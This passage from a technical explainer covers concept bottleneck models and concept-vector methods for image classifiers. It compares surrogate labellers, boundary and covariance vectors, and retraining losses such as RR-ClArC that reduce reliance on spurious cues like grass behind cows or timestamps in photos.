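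Let δ be the surrogate label minus the true label. For a linear layer with a standard loss, the projection learned from surrogate labels is faithful if the average of δ × a is zero for every activation a. Take an activation that is 1 for water and 0 otherwise. With random flips, the 25 missed boats contribute −25 and the 25 false boats on water contribute +25, so the average is zero. With the other source, the average is 100/400 = 0.25, and training puts undue weight on the water activation.

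Random flips don't satisfy the condition for every activation. A flip can only remove the label from a photograph of a boat, so the errors correlate negatively with any activation that detects boats, here with an average of −25/400 = −0.06. But this only compresses the scores into the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates boats from everything else.

### The oracle head

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested these ideas on Elements, a dataset of synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes that Nicolson and colleagues also used. They trained a small network on pictures with several objects, froze it, and added a concept layer for a 36-class task with one object per picture.

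They then compared a head trained on the concept scores in the usual way with an oracle head, a fixed rule that gives the correct class whenever the concept scores are correct. A trained head can compensate for wrong scores. For example, if the "red" unit reliably responds to blue, the trained head can learn to treat its score as a score for blue, but the oracle head will give the wrong class.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained head | Oracle head |
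|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, the task's own pictures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, several objects that all show the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one shows it | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, out-of-domain images such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25 per cent flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
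| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, a later version of DINO | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. When the concept layer was trained on out-of-domain examples, it scored 0.98 on similar images, but the oracle head classified only 21 per cent of the task's images correctly.

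Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO's labels led to a concept accuracy of 0.85, but the oracle head barely beat guessing, which would give 0.028. The detector rarely found the concepts, and accuracy was still high because most concepts are absent from most pictures. If each picture shows three concepts out of ten, a labeller that always answers "absent" is right 70 per cent of the time. With pictures in which all objects share the concept, concept accuracy was only 0.70 but the oracle head reached 0.99, probably because the vectors pointed in the right direction and only the thresholds were wrong.

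Comparing the vectors with the true concept directions is not a reliable check either. The average cosine similarity was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all four concept layers in the lower half of the table, including the one trained on random flips, which worked well.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations, where lower is better. Grounding DINO ranked first at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, the reverse of their order under the oracle head. The differences are small, and the correlation ignores how large the errors are, so it should not be the only basis for choosing a labeller.

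The good result for random flips may not carry over to harder tasks. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate label noise reduced class accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of interventions, and that a small group of vulnerable concepts caused most of the decline. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels at random and found that a different training loss often preserved the concept scores much better than the standard one, which suggests that random errors do not always cancel. Errors cancel only when each concept has many images and the model is too simple to memorise individual labels. A linear layer on pictures of plain shapes probably meets both conditions, but a large network that learns rare concepts may meet neither.

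### How the labellers do on photographs

Elements is also an unfair test for the labellers, because they were trained on natural images, which look very different from geometric shapes on a white background. Grounding DINO's score of 0.04 is therefore a poor guide to its performance on images of cows.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares concept labels produced by models with human labels on three image collections. It reports precision, the share of a labeller's positive labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the labeller finds. Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.64 on computer-generated 3D shapes, 0.56 and 0.54 on celebrity portraits, and 0.97 and 0.90 on the bird photographs of CUB. Even on the birds, CLIP reached only 0.53 and 0.58. LLaVA reached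 a precision of 0.92 on the birds, but the question it received began by naming the species, so it could have answered from general knowledge of the species without using the photograph.

Better labels can still contain systematic errors. In their appendix, Schmalwasser and colleagues analysed the first 50 concepts of CUB and found that the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the backbone's activations. Errors introduced by randomly flipping 40 per cent of the labels showed no such correlation. The researchers report no oracle-head result for CUB, so it is unclear how much harm the systematic errors do.

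*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) probably makes the most careful use of a detector. A language model first lists visual concepts for each class. Grounding DINO then searches each training image for the concepts listed for its class, and a concept gets the label 1 if the detector finds a box for it with a confidence above 0.15. The method drops concepts that the detector finds in no image, which removes many that nobody could see, such as "loud music". During training, some images are cropped to a single box and keep only the label for that box, so that the concept's unit learns from the object and less from its surroundings.

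On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97 for these labels. Debole and colleagues found a much higher precision, 0.97, for the same detector and dataset, possibly because the two teams averaged differently. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the recall from 0.99 to 0.87 and left the precision almost unchanged. The detector evidently gives false boxes about the same confidence scores as correct ones, so a stricter threshold does not filter them out.

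Searching an image only for the concepts of its own class can produce false labels. If the language model lists "grass" for cows but not for horses, a horse in a meadow gets the label "no grass", and the "grass" unit learns to detect cows. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) avoids this by labeling each concept on images chosen from all classes. It also records "not annotated" as a separate value, so that a missing label doesn't count as "absent".

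Labels from boxes did not make the bird classifier less dependent on backgrounds. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a collection of images of CUB birds pasted onto other scenes. The classifier was 69.83 per cent accurate, the same as an ordinary classifier with the same backbone.

### Adding a few human labels

A team can also label a few hundred images by hand and use a model to label the rest. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new image's label from labelled images with similar activations. The similarity of two images is proportional to exp(−r²/2ρ²), where r is the distance between their activations and ρ is a scale learned from the data. If no labelled image is close, the prediction is highly uncertain.

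They used as many human labels as it takes to fully annotate 340 images, and evaluated the concept scores with F1, which combines precision and recall. With CLIP's activations, the hybrid scored 0.91 on the 3D shapes, compared with 0.57 for the best of three models that relied on surrogate labels. On skin lesions it scored 0.67 against 0.42, and on portraits 0.69 against 0.58. The gain was smallest on birds, at 0.82 against 0.79, which fits the earlier finding that Grounding DINO's labels for birds are already good.

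Most of this gain seems to come from the human labels themselves. In two of eight comparisons, which covered four collections with two backbones each, a plain linear classifier trained on hand-labelled images did as well as the Gaussian process. Asking people only about the most uncertain concepts made little difference by the end. It improved F1 by one to three points with CLIP's activations, but with DINOv3's, choosing at random worked as well or better on all four collections. Labelling 340 images with CUB's 112 concepts takes 38,080 answers, more than Bogani and colleagues needed for their six concepts.

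### Auditing borrowed labels

A much smaller hand-labelled sample is enough to find out whether borrowed labels are usable, provided that it contains the right photographs. Suppose a model has labelled "grass" in 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of other animals, with these results:

| Photographs | Number | Labelled "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 950 |
| Cows on other ground | 50 | 30 |
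| Other animals on grass | 200 | 120 |
| Other animals on other ground | 800 | 8 |

The model's grass labels have high overall precision (97 per cent) and recall (93 per cent), but they are wrong for 60 per cent of the cows that are not on grass, compared with only 1 per cent of the other animals that are not on grass. The label therefore partly indicates the presence of a cow, and so would a unit trained on it.

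A random sample of 200 photographs would contain about five cows on other ground, too few to reveal this. The audit should cover each of the four groups with 30 to 50 photographs, even if someone has to search for them. It can reuse the 30 cows on sand, snow and other ground from the negative set for "grass", because it tests the labelling model and not the final classifier. With 30 photographs in a group, the margin of error is at most about 18 percentage points, which is wide but easily small enough to distinguish 60 per cent from 1 per cent.

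Annotators labeling the sample should not see the borrowed labels, and they need a "cannot tell" option. For each concept, the team compares error rates between the groups. Similar rates for photographs with and without cows suggest that the errors are fairly harmless, while a large difference means that the errors depend on the class. The same comparison works for any other property that might confuse the model, such as green walls or water.

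This comparison finds only the confusions that somebody thought of. To look for others, the team can correlate the errors with the backbone's activations, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did. With a sample as small as 200 photographs, chance alone produces correlations averaging about 0.06 in size, and about 26 of 512 activations will pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. The team can estimate how much correlation to expect from chance by shuffling the errors among the photographs and repeating the calculation.

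Once the team has trained the concept layer, it should also run a version of the oracle-head test. No fixed rule turns "horns", "udder" and "hooves" into "cow", so the team can train a simple head on the human concept labels for half of the sample. It then tests this head on the other half, first with the human labels and then with the layer's scores, converted to the same yes-or-no form. If accuracy drops from 90 per cent with the labels to 60 per cent with the scores, the scores cannot replace the human labels, however well the classifier's own head performs. When the concept labels come from another dataset such as Broden, this test matters more than the domain discriminator, which only measures how different the images are.

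The results for individual concepts show which concepts need more work. If a few concepts account for most of the errors, as Park and colleagues found, people can relabel those and keep the borrowed labels for the rest. If two people often disagree about a concept, the team should define it more precisely or drop it before attributing the errors to the model.

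## Turning the examples into a direction inside the network

Once a team has its positive and negative images for "grass", it passes them through the backbone. Each image then has a list of activations a and a label t, which is 1 for positive images and 0 for negative ones. There are two main ways to turn these lists into a concept vector. One finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The other finds the direction in which the activations tend to move when the label changes, which can be quite different.

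### Two formulas

Kim and colleagues used the first approach. They fitted a linear classifier, which computes w·a + b for each image and predicts "grass" if the result is positive. The weights w point at right angles to the boundary between the two predictions, and they serve as the concept vector. A support vector machine chooses w and b to minimise

average of max(0, 1 − s(w·a + b)) + λ‖w‖,

where s is +1 for positive images and −1 for negative ones, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. An image adds nothing to the first term if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare. Logistic regression instead converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·a + b))), and chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most likely. Either method produces a boundary vector.

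The second approach computes the covariance between each activation and the label:

v = Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄),

where the sum runs over all images and the bars denote averages. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, call this the signal vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that with yes-or-no labels it has the same direction as the difference between the two sets' mean activations, which is the formula behind the earlier toy network. The method that Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, propose subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the positive ones, and this gives the same direction again.

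A boundary vector also depends on how the activations vary within each group. For example, the vector for Fisher's discriminant, a close relative of the support vector machine, is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two groups and Σ is the covariance of the activations within them. If the activations vary independently and by the same amount, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the difference of means. Otherwise it tilts the vector away from directions with a lot of unrelated variation. This improves the classification, but the vector may no longer point in the direction in which grass moves the activations.

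Boundary vectors also depend on the scale of each activation. Suppose grass raises two activations equally, so its effect is (1, 1), and logistic regression finds the weights (1, 1). If the first activation is multiplied by ten, the effect becomes (10, 1). Pahde and colleagues show that the first weight shrinks by the same factor, so the weights become (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the effect and the weights drops from 1 to 0.20. The covariance vector scales with the activations, so it still points in the direction of the effect.

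### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has two activations, (t + n, n), where t is 1 if the image shows grass and 0 otherwise, and n is the size of the cow. Adding grass without changing the cow moves the activations by (1, 0), so this is the true effect of the grass concept.

Suppose the first activation is t + n and the second is n, where t represents grass and n is the size of the cow, which is independent of grass. The best separator is (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first leaves exactly t. Grass changes only the first activation, so its true effect is (1, 0), and the separator's cosine similarity with that effect is only 0.71. The covariance vector is also (1, 0), because the second activation doesn't covary with grass.

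An ideal cow score would be the second activation alone, which ignores grass. But its sensitivity to the boundary vector (1, −1), scaled to length 1, is −0.71, so a retraining cost function that penalises this sensitivity would penalise the ideal score. It would not penalise the sum of the two activations, t + 2n, which has zero sensitivity to the boundary vector but still rises when someone adds grass.

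The covariance vector is only right because grass and cows are independent here. Other image sets give different results:

| Relation between cows and grass in the example images | Boundary vector | Covariance vector |
|---|---|---|
| n is independent noise | (1, −1), cosine 0.71 | (1, 0), cosine 1 |
| n is t plus independent noise | (1, −1), cosine 0.71 | (2, 1), cosine 0.89 |
| n is independent noise minus t | (1, −1), cosine 0.71 | (0, −1), cosine 0 |

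The last two rows have the same mismatches as the earlier toy network. When the positive images contain more cow than the negative ones, the covariance vector represents grass plus some cow, and in the reverse case it misses grass entirely.

A better solver could not fix this. In the second row, the activations are (2t + m, t + m), where m is the independent noise. A different network, in which grass alone moves the activations by (2, 1), would produce the same activations from images with no link between grass and cows. No formula that uses only activations and labels can distinguish the two networks. Distinguishing them requires better matched negatives or images in which someone has changed only the grass.

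### Adding the concept and measuring the change

Dreyer and colleagues used such images to test concept vectors. In three datasets, they added an artefact, a visual cue unrelated to the task, to some training images of one class. They put a timestamp on everyday photographs, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, where it is hardly visible. Networks trained on these images could use the artefact as a shortcut.

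To find the artefact's true direction, they ran each image through the network with and without the artefact and recorded the change in activations, Δa. The overall alignment of a concept vector is its cosine similarity with the average of Δa over all images. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the covariance vector scored over 90 per cent on all three datasets. The vectors from support vector machines and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression scored below 60 per cent. Two other architectures gave similar results.

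On these three datasets, heatmaps of where each vector responded highlighted the artefact about equally well for every type of vector, so they would not have revealed this difference.

Alignment was lower when the team compared the vector with the change in each image separately. One reason is that an artefact sometimes barely changes the image, as when a black timestamp lands on a dark background. It's also possible that no single direction fits every image. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), a study of language models, estimated the direction that most promotes a concept at different points in different texts. It reports that a direction taken from one context kept only 10 to 40 per cent of its alignment in another, and that in early layers the directions were almost at right angles. Image classifiers may behave differently, but this is a reason to look at alignment for individual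 images as well as the average.

Pahde and colleagues, largely the same group, later repeated the comparison in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using timestamps, brightness and the body parts of computer-generated birds. The covariance vector was better aligned in every layer, while the support vector machine was better at separating the two groups. Rescaling the activations improved the alignment of the boundary vectors, but it remained worse than the covariance vector's.

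They also retrained networks to be less sensitive to each vector, then measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact:

| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Best of four boundary vectors | Covariance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

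The covariance vector did best in three of these four comparisons. Its largest advantage was for ResNet-18 with timestamps, but there it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, whereas the boundary vectors kept it at 0.82 or more. With sticking plasters, a real artefact in skin photographs, the choice of vector made no difference to ResNet-18, and the covariance vector did slightly worse on EfficientNet-B0. This was a weak test because both networks hardly relied on the plasters to begin with.

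The covariance vector might also work less well for grass than for the artefacts. A computer can add a timestamp to any photograph without changing anything else, but grass tends to appear with cows, sky and fences.

### Tests on ordinary photographs

*Probing the Probes* studied 148 kinds of object in ordinary photographs, where such correlations are common. It first showed that a vector's classification accuracy reveals little about what the vector represents. For each concept, such as "horse", the researchers trained a classifier and collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier to separate these images from other images without horses. Although its training images did not contain the concept, the second classifier recognised it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, against 81 per cent for the normal classifier. The average cosine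 similarity between the two classifiers' vectors was 0.62.

They then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55 for boundary vectors and from 0.80 to 0.54 for covariance vectors, where guessing would give 0.50. Vectors fitted to the outlines of the objects scored just 0.63 on normal images but fell only to 0.59 on the altered ones. The covariance vector therefore does not protect against correlated backgrounds. It overlapped most with the change in activations caused by swapping the background, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09, compared with 0.06 for boundary vectors and 0.01 for outline vectors.

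Increasing each set from 10 to 250 images of the same kind did not improve the covariance vector's accuracy either, though it did improve that of the boundary vectors. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one exception barely moves the mean, but a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate that image.

These results are consistent with the alignment tests. Detecting an object is a classification task, so boundary vectors should do well at it, and the data resemble the second row of the two-activation example. *Probing the Probes* suggests that covariance vectors may be good for removing biases because they capture everything correlated with the concept. This would be a drawback for the cow classifier, because cows are correlated with grass.

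The FastCAV experiments seem hard to reconcile with the large gap that Dreyer and colleagues found. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared mean-based vectors with support vector machines in eight large networks, mostly using textures as concepts and random photographs as negatives. The two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 in the seven networks where the comparison finished. One possible reason is that they used only 120 images per vector in layers with 100,000 or more activations. In such a space, most images help define the boundary, so the support vector machine behaves more like an average. With more images and fewer activations, the two methods can differ more.

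Their mean-based vectors were on average 46 times faster to compute and much more consistent when the random negatives changed. For ResNet50, their average similarity across different negatives was 0.82, against 0.40 for the support vector machine's vectors. The two methods classified about as well overall, with some exceptions. In one layer of a vision transformer, a mean-based vector was 55 per cent accurate and the support vector machine's was 95 per cent accurate. The team suspects that the two means were too close together compared with the spread of the images. These comparisons don't measure whether the vector matches the true effect of the concept.

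*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) constructs the vector in another way. It pairs positive and negative examples on either side of the boundary and finds the direction most similar to the differences within the pairs. In a small network for handwritten digits, these vectors almost always changed the class scores more than ordinary boundary vectors did. But the paper doesn't compare them with covariance vectors, and a large effect on the output doesn't show that a vector represents the right concept.

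The covariance vector is the better default for suppressing grass, provided the positive and negative sets are well matched. The units of a concept layer, however, have to detect whether a concept is present, and Pahde and colleagues recommend boundary vectors for that.

### Choosing the layer

Early layers mostly represent simple properties such as colours and edges, and later layers represent objects and their parts. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked about 47 texture concepts in the four blocks of a ResNet50 as it trained, and ranked them in each block by how early and how well a vector could detect them. "Wave" ranked first in the first block, second in the next and 32nd in the last, while "lined" ranked near the top in all four. Textures were generally easier to detect in the early and middle blocks. Grass is partly a texture, so a middle layer may represent it better than the last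 one, whereas "horns" probably needs a later layer.

Most retraining studies nevertheless use the last convolutional layer. Gupta and colleagues chose it because its features are more abstract and closer to concepts people can name. Pahde and colleagues found that corrections worked better in layers near the output, but they tested this only for timestamps and brightness. *Probing the Probes* warns against choosing a layer by classification accuracy, which tends to rise in later layers. In several late layers of its ResNet50, moving activations along the "dog" vector did not clearly favour dog breeds.

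The choice of layer also determines which parts of the network can change. Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to and including the chosen one, because retraining them could shift the direction for grass and make the vector outdated. If the vector is in the last convolutional layer, only the few layers after it can learn to ignore grass. Choosing an earlier layer lets more of the network adapt. Gupta and colleagues instead allow recomputing the vector during training, but found that this made little difference because their retraining converged quickly.

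A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each of its channels. The last one in ResNet50 has 2,048 channels with 7 × 7 positions each, or 100,352 activations. Summing each channel over its grid before fitting the vector leaves 2,048 numbers and prevents the vector from encoding where in the frame the concept appears. This step takes almost no computation, and in *Probing the Probes* it slightly raised the accuracy of boundary vectors on random backgrounds, from 0.55 to 0.57.

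Another option is to use only the activations that belong to the concept. *ConEx* outlines the concept in each image. In convolutional networks, it carries the outline through the layers and keeps only the activations inside it. This avoids the artificial edges that painting over the rest of the image would create. In vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, it averages the activations of the patches that overlap the outline. For grass, this would exclude most of the cow from the vector, although a transformer's patch activations also contain information from the rest of the image.

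The team can choose the layer with a small alignment test. They edit 50 photographs of cows on sand, snow and other ground, replacing the ground with grass and leaving the cows unchanged. In each candidate layer, they then compare the resulting change in activations with the concept vector. If a layer's average change is reliable, it could itself serve as the concept vector.

### Borrowing the vector from another network

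A classifier that has learned to confuse grass with cows may not have a clean direction for grass in any layer. Gupta and colleagues therefore learn the concept in a second network, the teacher, and translate it into the activations of the classifier they want to correct, the student. Their main teacher is DINO, and the translation takes four steps:

1. They pass the positive and negative images through both networks and record the teacher's activations f_t and the student's activations f_s for each image.
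2. They train a small encoder E to predict f_s from f_t, and a decoder D to recover f_t from the encoder's output. The training cost is the squared difference between E(f_t) and f_s plus the squared difference between D(E(f_t)) and f_t.
3. They freeze all three parts and compute E(f_t) for every example image. Logistic regression then separates the positive images from the negative ones. Its weights form a boundary vector with the same number of entries as the student's activations.
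4. They use this vector in the concept loss and retrain the student.

In the experiment with coloured digits, the translated vector for "red" had a cosine similarity of 0.287 with the activations for red patches and −0.044 with those for red zeros. It therefore separated the colour from the digit, which the student's own vector did not do.

If the encoder predicted the student's activations perfectly, the translated vector would be identical to the one learned directly in the student, including its bias. Translation helps only because the encoder is too small, and is trained on too few images, to copy the student exactly. Gupta and colleagues report that larger encoders predicted the activations more accurately but made the retrained student worse. They give no rule for choosing the encoder's size, so a team would have to tune it on images that break the correlation between grass and cows.

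To test how much the teacher's own bias matters, they replaced DINO with a network of the same design as the student. They trained this new teacher on coloured digits and varied the share of digits that had the colour tied to their class. The student's test images had reversed colours, and before retraining it classified almost none of them correctly.

| Bias in the teacher's training data | Student accuracy after retraining |
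|---|---|
| 5% | 40.47% |
| 10% | 33.18% |
| 25% | 30.38% |
| 75% | 28.74% |
| 90% | 23.23% |
| 100% | 23.63% |
| No teacher, vector learned in the student | 26.97% |

The small teacher with 5 per cent bias did almost as well as DINO, which led to 41.83 per cent in the comparable setting. Evidently, a teacher need not be large if its training data are nearly unbiased. Teachers with 90 per cent bias or more gave worse results than no teacher. Gupta and colleagues attribute the loss at 100 per cent to errors in the translation, since that teacher had learned the same bias as the student.

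An unbiased teacher can fail too. With a teacher trained on ordinary greyscale digits, accuracy was only 23.6 per cent, because the teacher's training images contained no colour and it could not represent "red". A teacher for "grass" therefore needs training images of grass both with and without cows. Even DINO's training images may show cows mostly in meadows, so the team should run the alignment test on the translated vector in the student before retraining.

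## Cost functions that change how the output responds to a concept

With a vector for "grass", the team can continue training the cow classifier under a cost that discourages it from responding to grass. The general form is

total cost = task loss + λ × concept loss.

The task loss is the ordinary training loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The concept loss measures reliance on grass, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, training does not penalize the use of grass. If λ is too large, training damages the classifier. When Dreyer and colleagues raised λ, accuracy on images with a spurious cue rose at first and then fell, probably because the concept vector overlapped with features that the task needs.

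### Penalising the angle

Gupta and colleagues take the gradient g of the task loss with respect to the activations and define the concept loss of an image as

|cos(g, v)| = |g · v| / (‖g‖ ‖v‖),

where v is the concept vector. The result is 0 if a small step along v leaves the task loss unchanged, and 1 if g and v lie on the same line. Without the absolute value, training could push the cosine below zero, and the network would start to treat grass as evidence against cows.

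In a network with two classes, g equals the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, multiplied by −(1 − p). This factor shrinks as the network becomes more confident, but the cosine does not depend on the length of g. A cow that the network recognises with 99 per cent confidence therefore counts as much as one it recognises with 60 per cent.

An inner layer has no correct answer from which to compute a task loss, so Gupta and colleagues construct a substitute. They sort the activations of each class's training images into K clusters and use the cluster centres P₁ to P_K as the prototype of the class. An image with activations a then has the prototype loss

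(1/K) Σ ‖a − P_k‖²,

and the concept loss uses the gradient of this quantity instead. As the network changes, they recompute the centres from time to time and move the old ones 30 per cent of the way towards the new ones. Seven clusters worked best.

The gradient of the prototype loss is 2(a − P̄), where P̄ is the mean of the centres, so the concept loss becomes |cos(a − P̄, v)|. It is large when an image differs from the average of its class mainly in its amount of grass. The head does not appear in this formula, so the loss acts only on the backbone. The loss also compares images only within a class. If every cow in the training set stood on grass, the class average would include grass too, and the loss would hardly penalise a network for using grass to tell cows from horses. This version still did better in the experiments than the one based on the task loss, which the formula does not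 explain.

### Penalising the size of the response

Dreyer and colleagues call their method RR-ClArC, short for "Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation". For a single output f, their concept loss is

(∇f(a) · v)².

If v has length 1, this is the square of the sensitivity. With several classes, they first combine the class scores s₁ to s_k into one number, using a weight m for each class:

(∇(m₁s₁ + … + m_k s_k) · v)².

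If every class has the weight 1, the loss can be zero even when the class scores are sensitive to the concept. For example, if the cow score has a sensitivity to grass of 3 and the horse score has a sensitivity of −3, the two cancel. Dreyer and colleagues therefore choose each weight at random from 1 and −1 for every image. In this example, the loss is then 0 in half of the cases and 36 in the other half, an average of 18, which equals 3² + (−3)². For any number of classes, random signs make the average loss equal to the sum of the squared sensitivities.

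The weights also make it possible to correct only one class. In one experiment, a network had learned to recognise the tench, a fish, by a timestamp in the picture. It also used similar features to recognise digital clocks, for which they are legitimate evidence. Setting the weight to 1 for "tench" and 0 for all other classes removed much of the network's reliance on the timestamp to recognise tench, and preserved accuracy on the 20 classes that responded most strongly to timestamps. Correcting all classes lowered accuracy on those 20 classes.

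### Comparing the two losses

The two losses can react very differently to the same change in the network. In the following table, the concept vector is (1, 0), so only the first entry of the gradient concerns grass:

| Gradient | Absolute cosine | Squared product |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 9 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| (3, 40) | 0.07 | 9 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking the gradient tenfold cuts the squared product by 99 per cent and leaves the cosine at 0.6. A network can therefore reduce the squared product by making its output change less in every direction. For example, dividing all its class scores by ten doesn't change the labels it predicts or the relative importance of grass.

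The task loss works against this flattening because it falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. In a two-class network, −log p rises from 0.007 to 0.47 when the correct class's logit lead shrinks from 5 to 0.5. But with a large enough λ, flattening can still reduce the total cost. After retraining with the squared product, the team should also check the length of the whole gradient. If it has shrunk as much as the sensitivity to grass, the network has merely become less confident.

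Flattening the output does not lower the cosine, but a network can lower it by responding more strongly to everything other than grass. In the third row, the response to everything else is ten times as large, so the cosine falls to 0.07 although the sensitivity to grass is still 3. The cosine is also unstable where the output is almost flat. A gradient of (0.001, 0) gets the full penalty of 1, even though grass barely affects the output.

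These differences may matter less in practice than in theory. Dreyer and colleagues tried the absolute product, the squared product and the cosine in the same network, VGG-16, and none did clearly better than the others. But the scale of λ does change. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with values near 20, whereas Dreyer and colleagues used 10⁸ for one network and 5 × 10¹¹ for another on the same X-rays. A value of λ from one paper therefore can't be assumed to suit a different loss or network.

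### Changing the activations

Two older methods by Anders and colleagues, P-ClArC and A-ClArC, equalise the amount of the concept in all images by changing their activations:

a′ = a + (t − a · v)v.

Here v has length 1, a · v is the amount of the concept in the image, and t is the amount that every image should have. P-ClArC ("projective") sets t to the average of a · v over images without the cue, and A-ClArC ("augmentive") sets it to the average over images with the cue.

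The earlier photograph has activations (2, 3), so its amount of grass along the vector (0.6, 0.8) is 3.6, and its cow score, a₁ + 2a₂, is 8. If the average amount of grass is 1 in photographs without grass, P-ClArC changes the activations to (0.44, 0.92), and the cow score drops to 2.28. If the average is 4 in photographs with grass, A-ClArC changes the activations to (2.24, 3.32), and the score rises to 8.88.

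P-ClArC can work without retraining, as an extra step inside the finished network. A-ClArC adds the cue during retraining, so the layers after the change learn to classify images that all seem to show grass. Both methods change the activations for every class, so they can't protect the digital clocks. They also remove any useful information that lies along the same vector, such as part of the evidence for cows.

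### Results in the original papers

Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested their loss on three sets of handwritten digits and on the BFFHQ faces. In the training images, the digit can be predicted from the colour in ColorMNIST, the texture in TextureMNIST and a grey patch at the edge in DecoyMNIST. These links do not hold in the test images. Gupta and colleagues take the concept vector from a second network, the "teacher".

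| Dataset | Accuracy before | Vector from the network itself | Vector from the teacher | With an added local loss | TCAV score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.1% | 26.97% | 41.83% | 50.93% | 0.52, 0.21 |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.84% | 87.49% | 98.58% | 98.98% | 0.57, 0.45 |
| TextureMNIST | 11.23% | 38.72% | 48.82% | 56.57% | 0.68, 0.43 |
| BFFHQ | 56.87% | 59.4% | 63% | not used | 0.78, 0.13 |

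The local loss is an existing penalty on the network's response to individual pixels. On ColorMNIST, the retrained network read 42 per cent of the coloured digits correctly, compared with 31 per cent for the best competing method. It also beat the best competing score on TextureMNIST, which was 11.35 per cent. These were real advances, but the network is still far from ignoring colour, since an ordinary network reads plain digits almost perfectly. On DecoyMNIST, three competitors were about as good, at 97 to 99 per cent.

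Accuracy on ColorMNIST depended heavily on the choice of gradient. With a vector from the teacher, it was 25.55 per cent for the gradient of the class scores, 30.94 per cent for the task loss, 40.02 per cent for fixed prototypes and 41.83 per cent for updated ones. With neither a teacher nor prototypes, accuracy was 9.96 per cent, no better than guessing among ten digits. The 50.93 per cent listed for teacher and prototypes together in the paper's table of components includes the local loss, so the comparable result is 41.83 per cent.

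Gupta and colleagues present the lower TCAV scores as evidence of reduced bias. Dreyer and colleagues consider 0.5 neutral, because an irrelevant concept should raise the output about as often as it lowers it. By that standard, the scores for texture and grey patches improved, but those for colour and age moved further from neutral. The age score went from 0.28 above neutral to 0.37 below it, which could mean that the network now uses age in the opposite direction. However, the score measures only how often a concept raises the output, not by how much, so the remaining effect may be tiny.

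Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC with the artefacts described earlier: brightened X-rays of children's hands (Bone Age), messages hidden in skin images (ISIC) and timestamps in everyday photographs (ImageNet). They added a correlation that occurs naturally in the celebrity portraits of CelebA, where people with visible collars rarely have blonde hair. After ten more rounds of training, VGG-16 reached the following accuracy on images that contain the cue:

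| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Clean images, before and after RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, brightness | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% | 78.8%, 78.8% |
| ISIC, hidden message | 34.9% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% | 76.2%, 74.3% |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 43.5% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 68.7%, 68.5% |
| CelebA, collar | 82.8% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 93.7%, 93.6% |

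Across the four datasets and three networks, RR-ClArC always performed best on images with the cue, tying once with P-ClArC. It reduced accuracy on clean images more in two of the networks than in the third. In EfficientNet-B0, clean accuracy fell from 84.2 to 78.7 per cent for ISIC and from 96.6 to 92.0 per cent for CelebA. P-ClArC was less reliable, cutting the same network's clean accuracy for ISIC to 19.7 per cent.

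### An independent comparison

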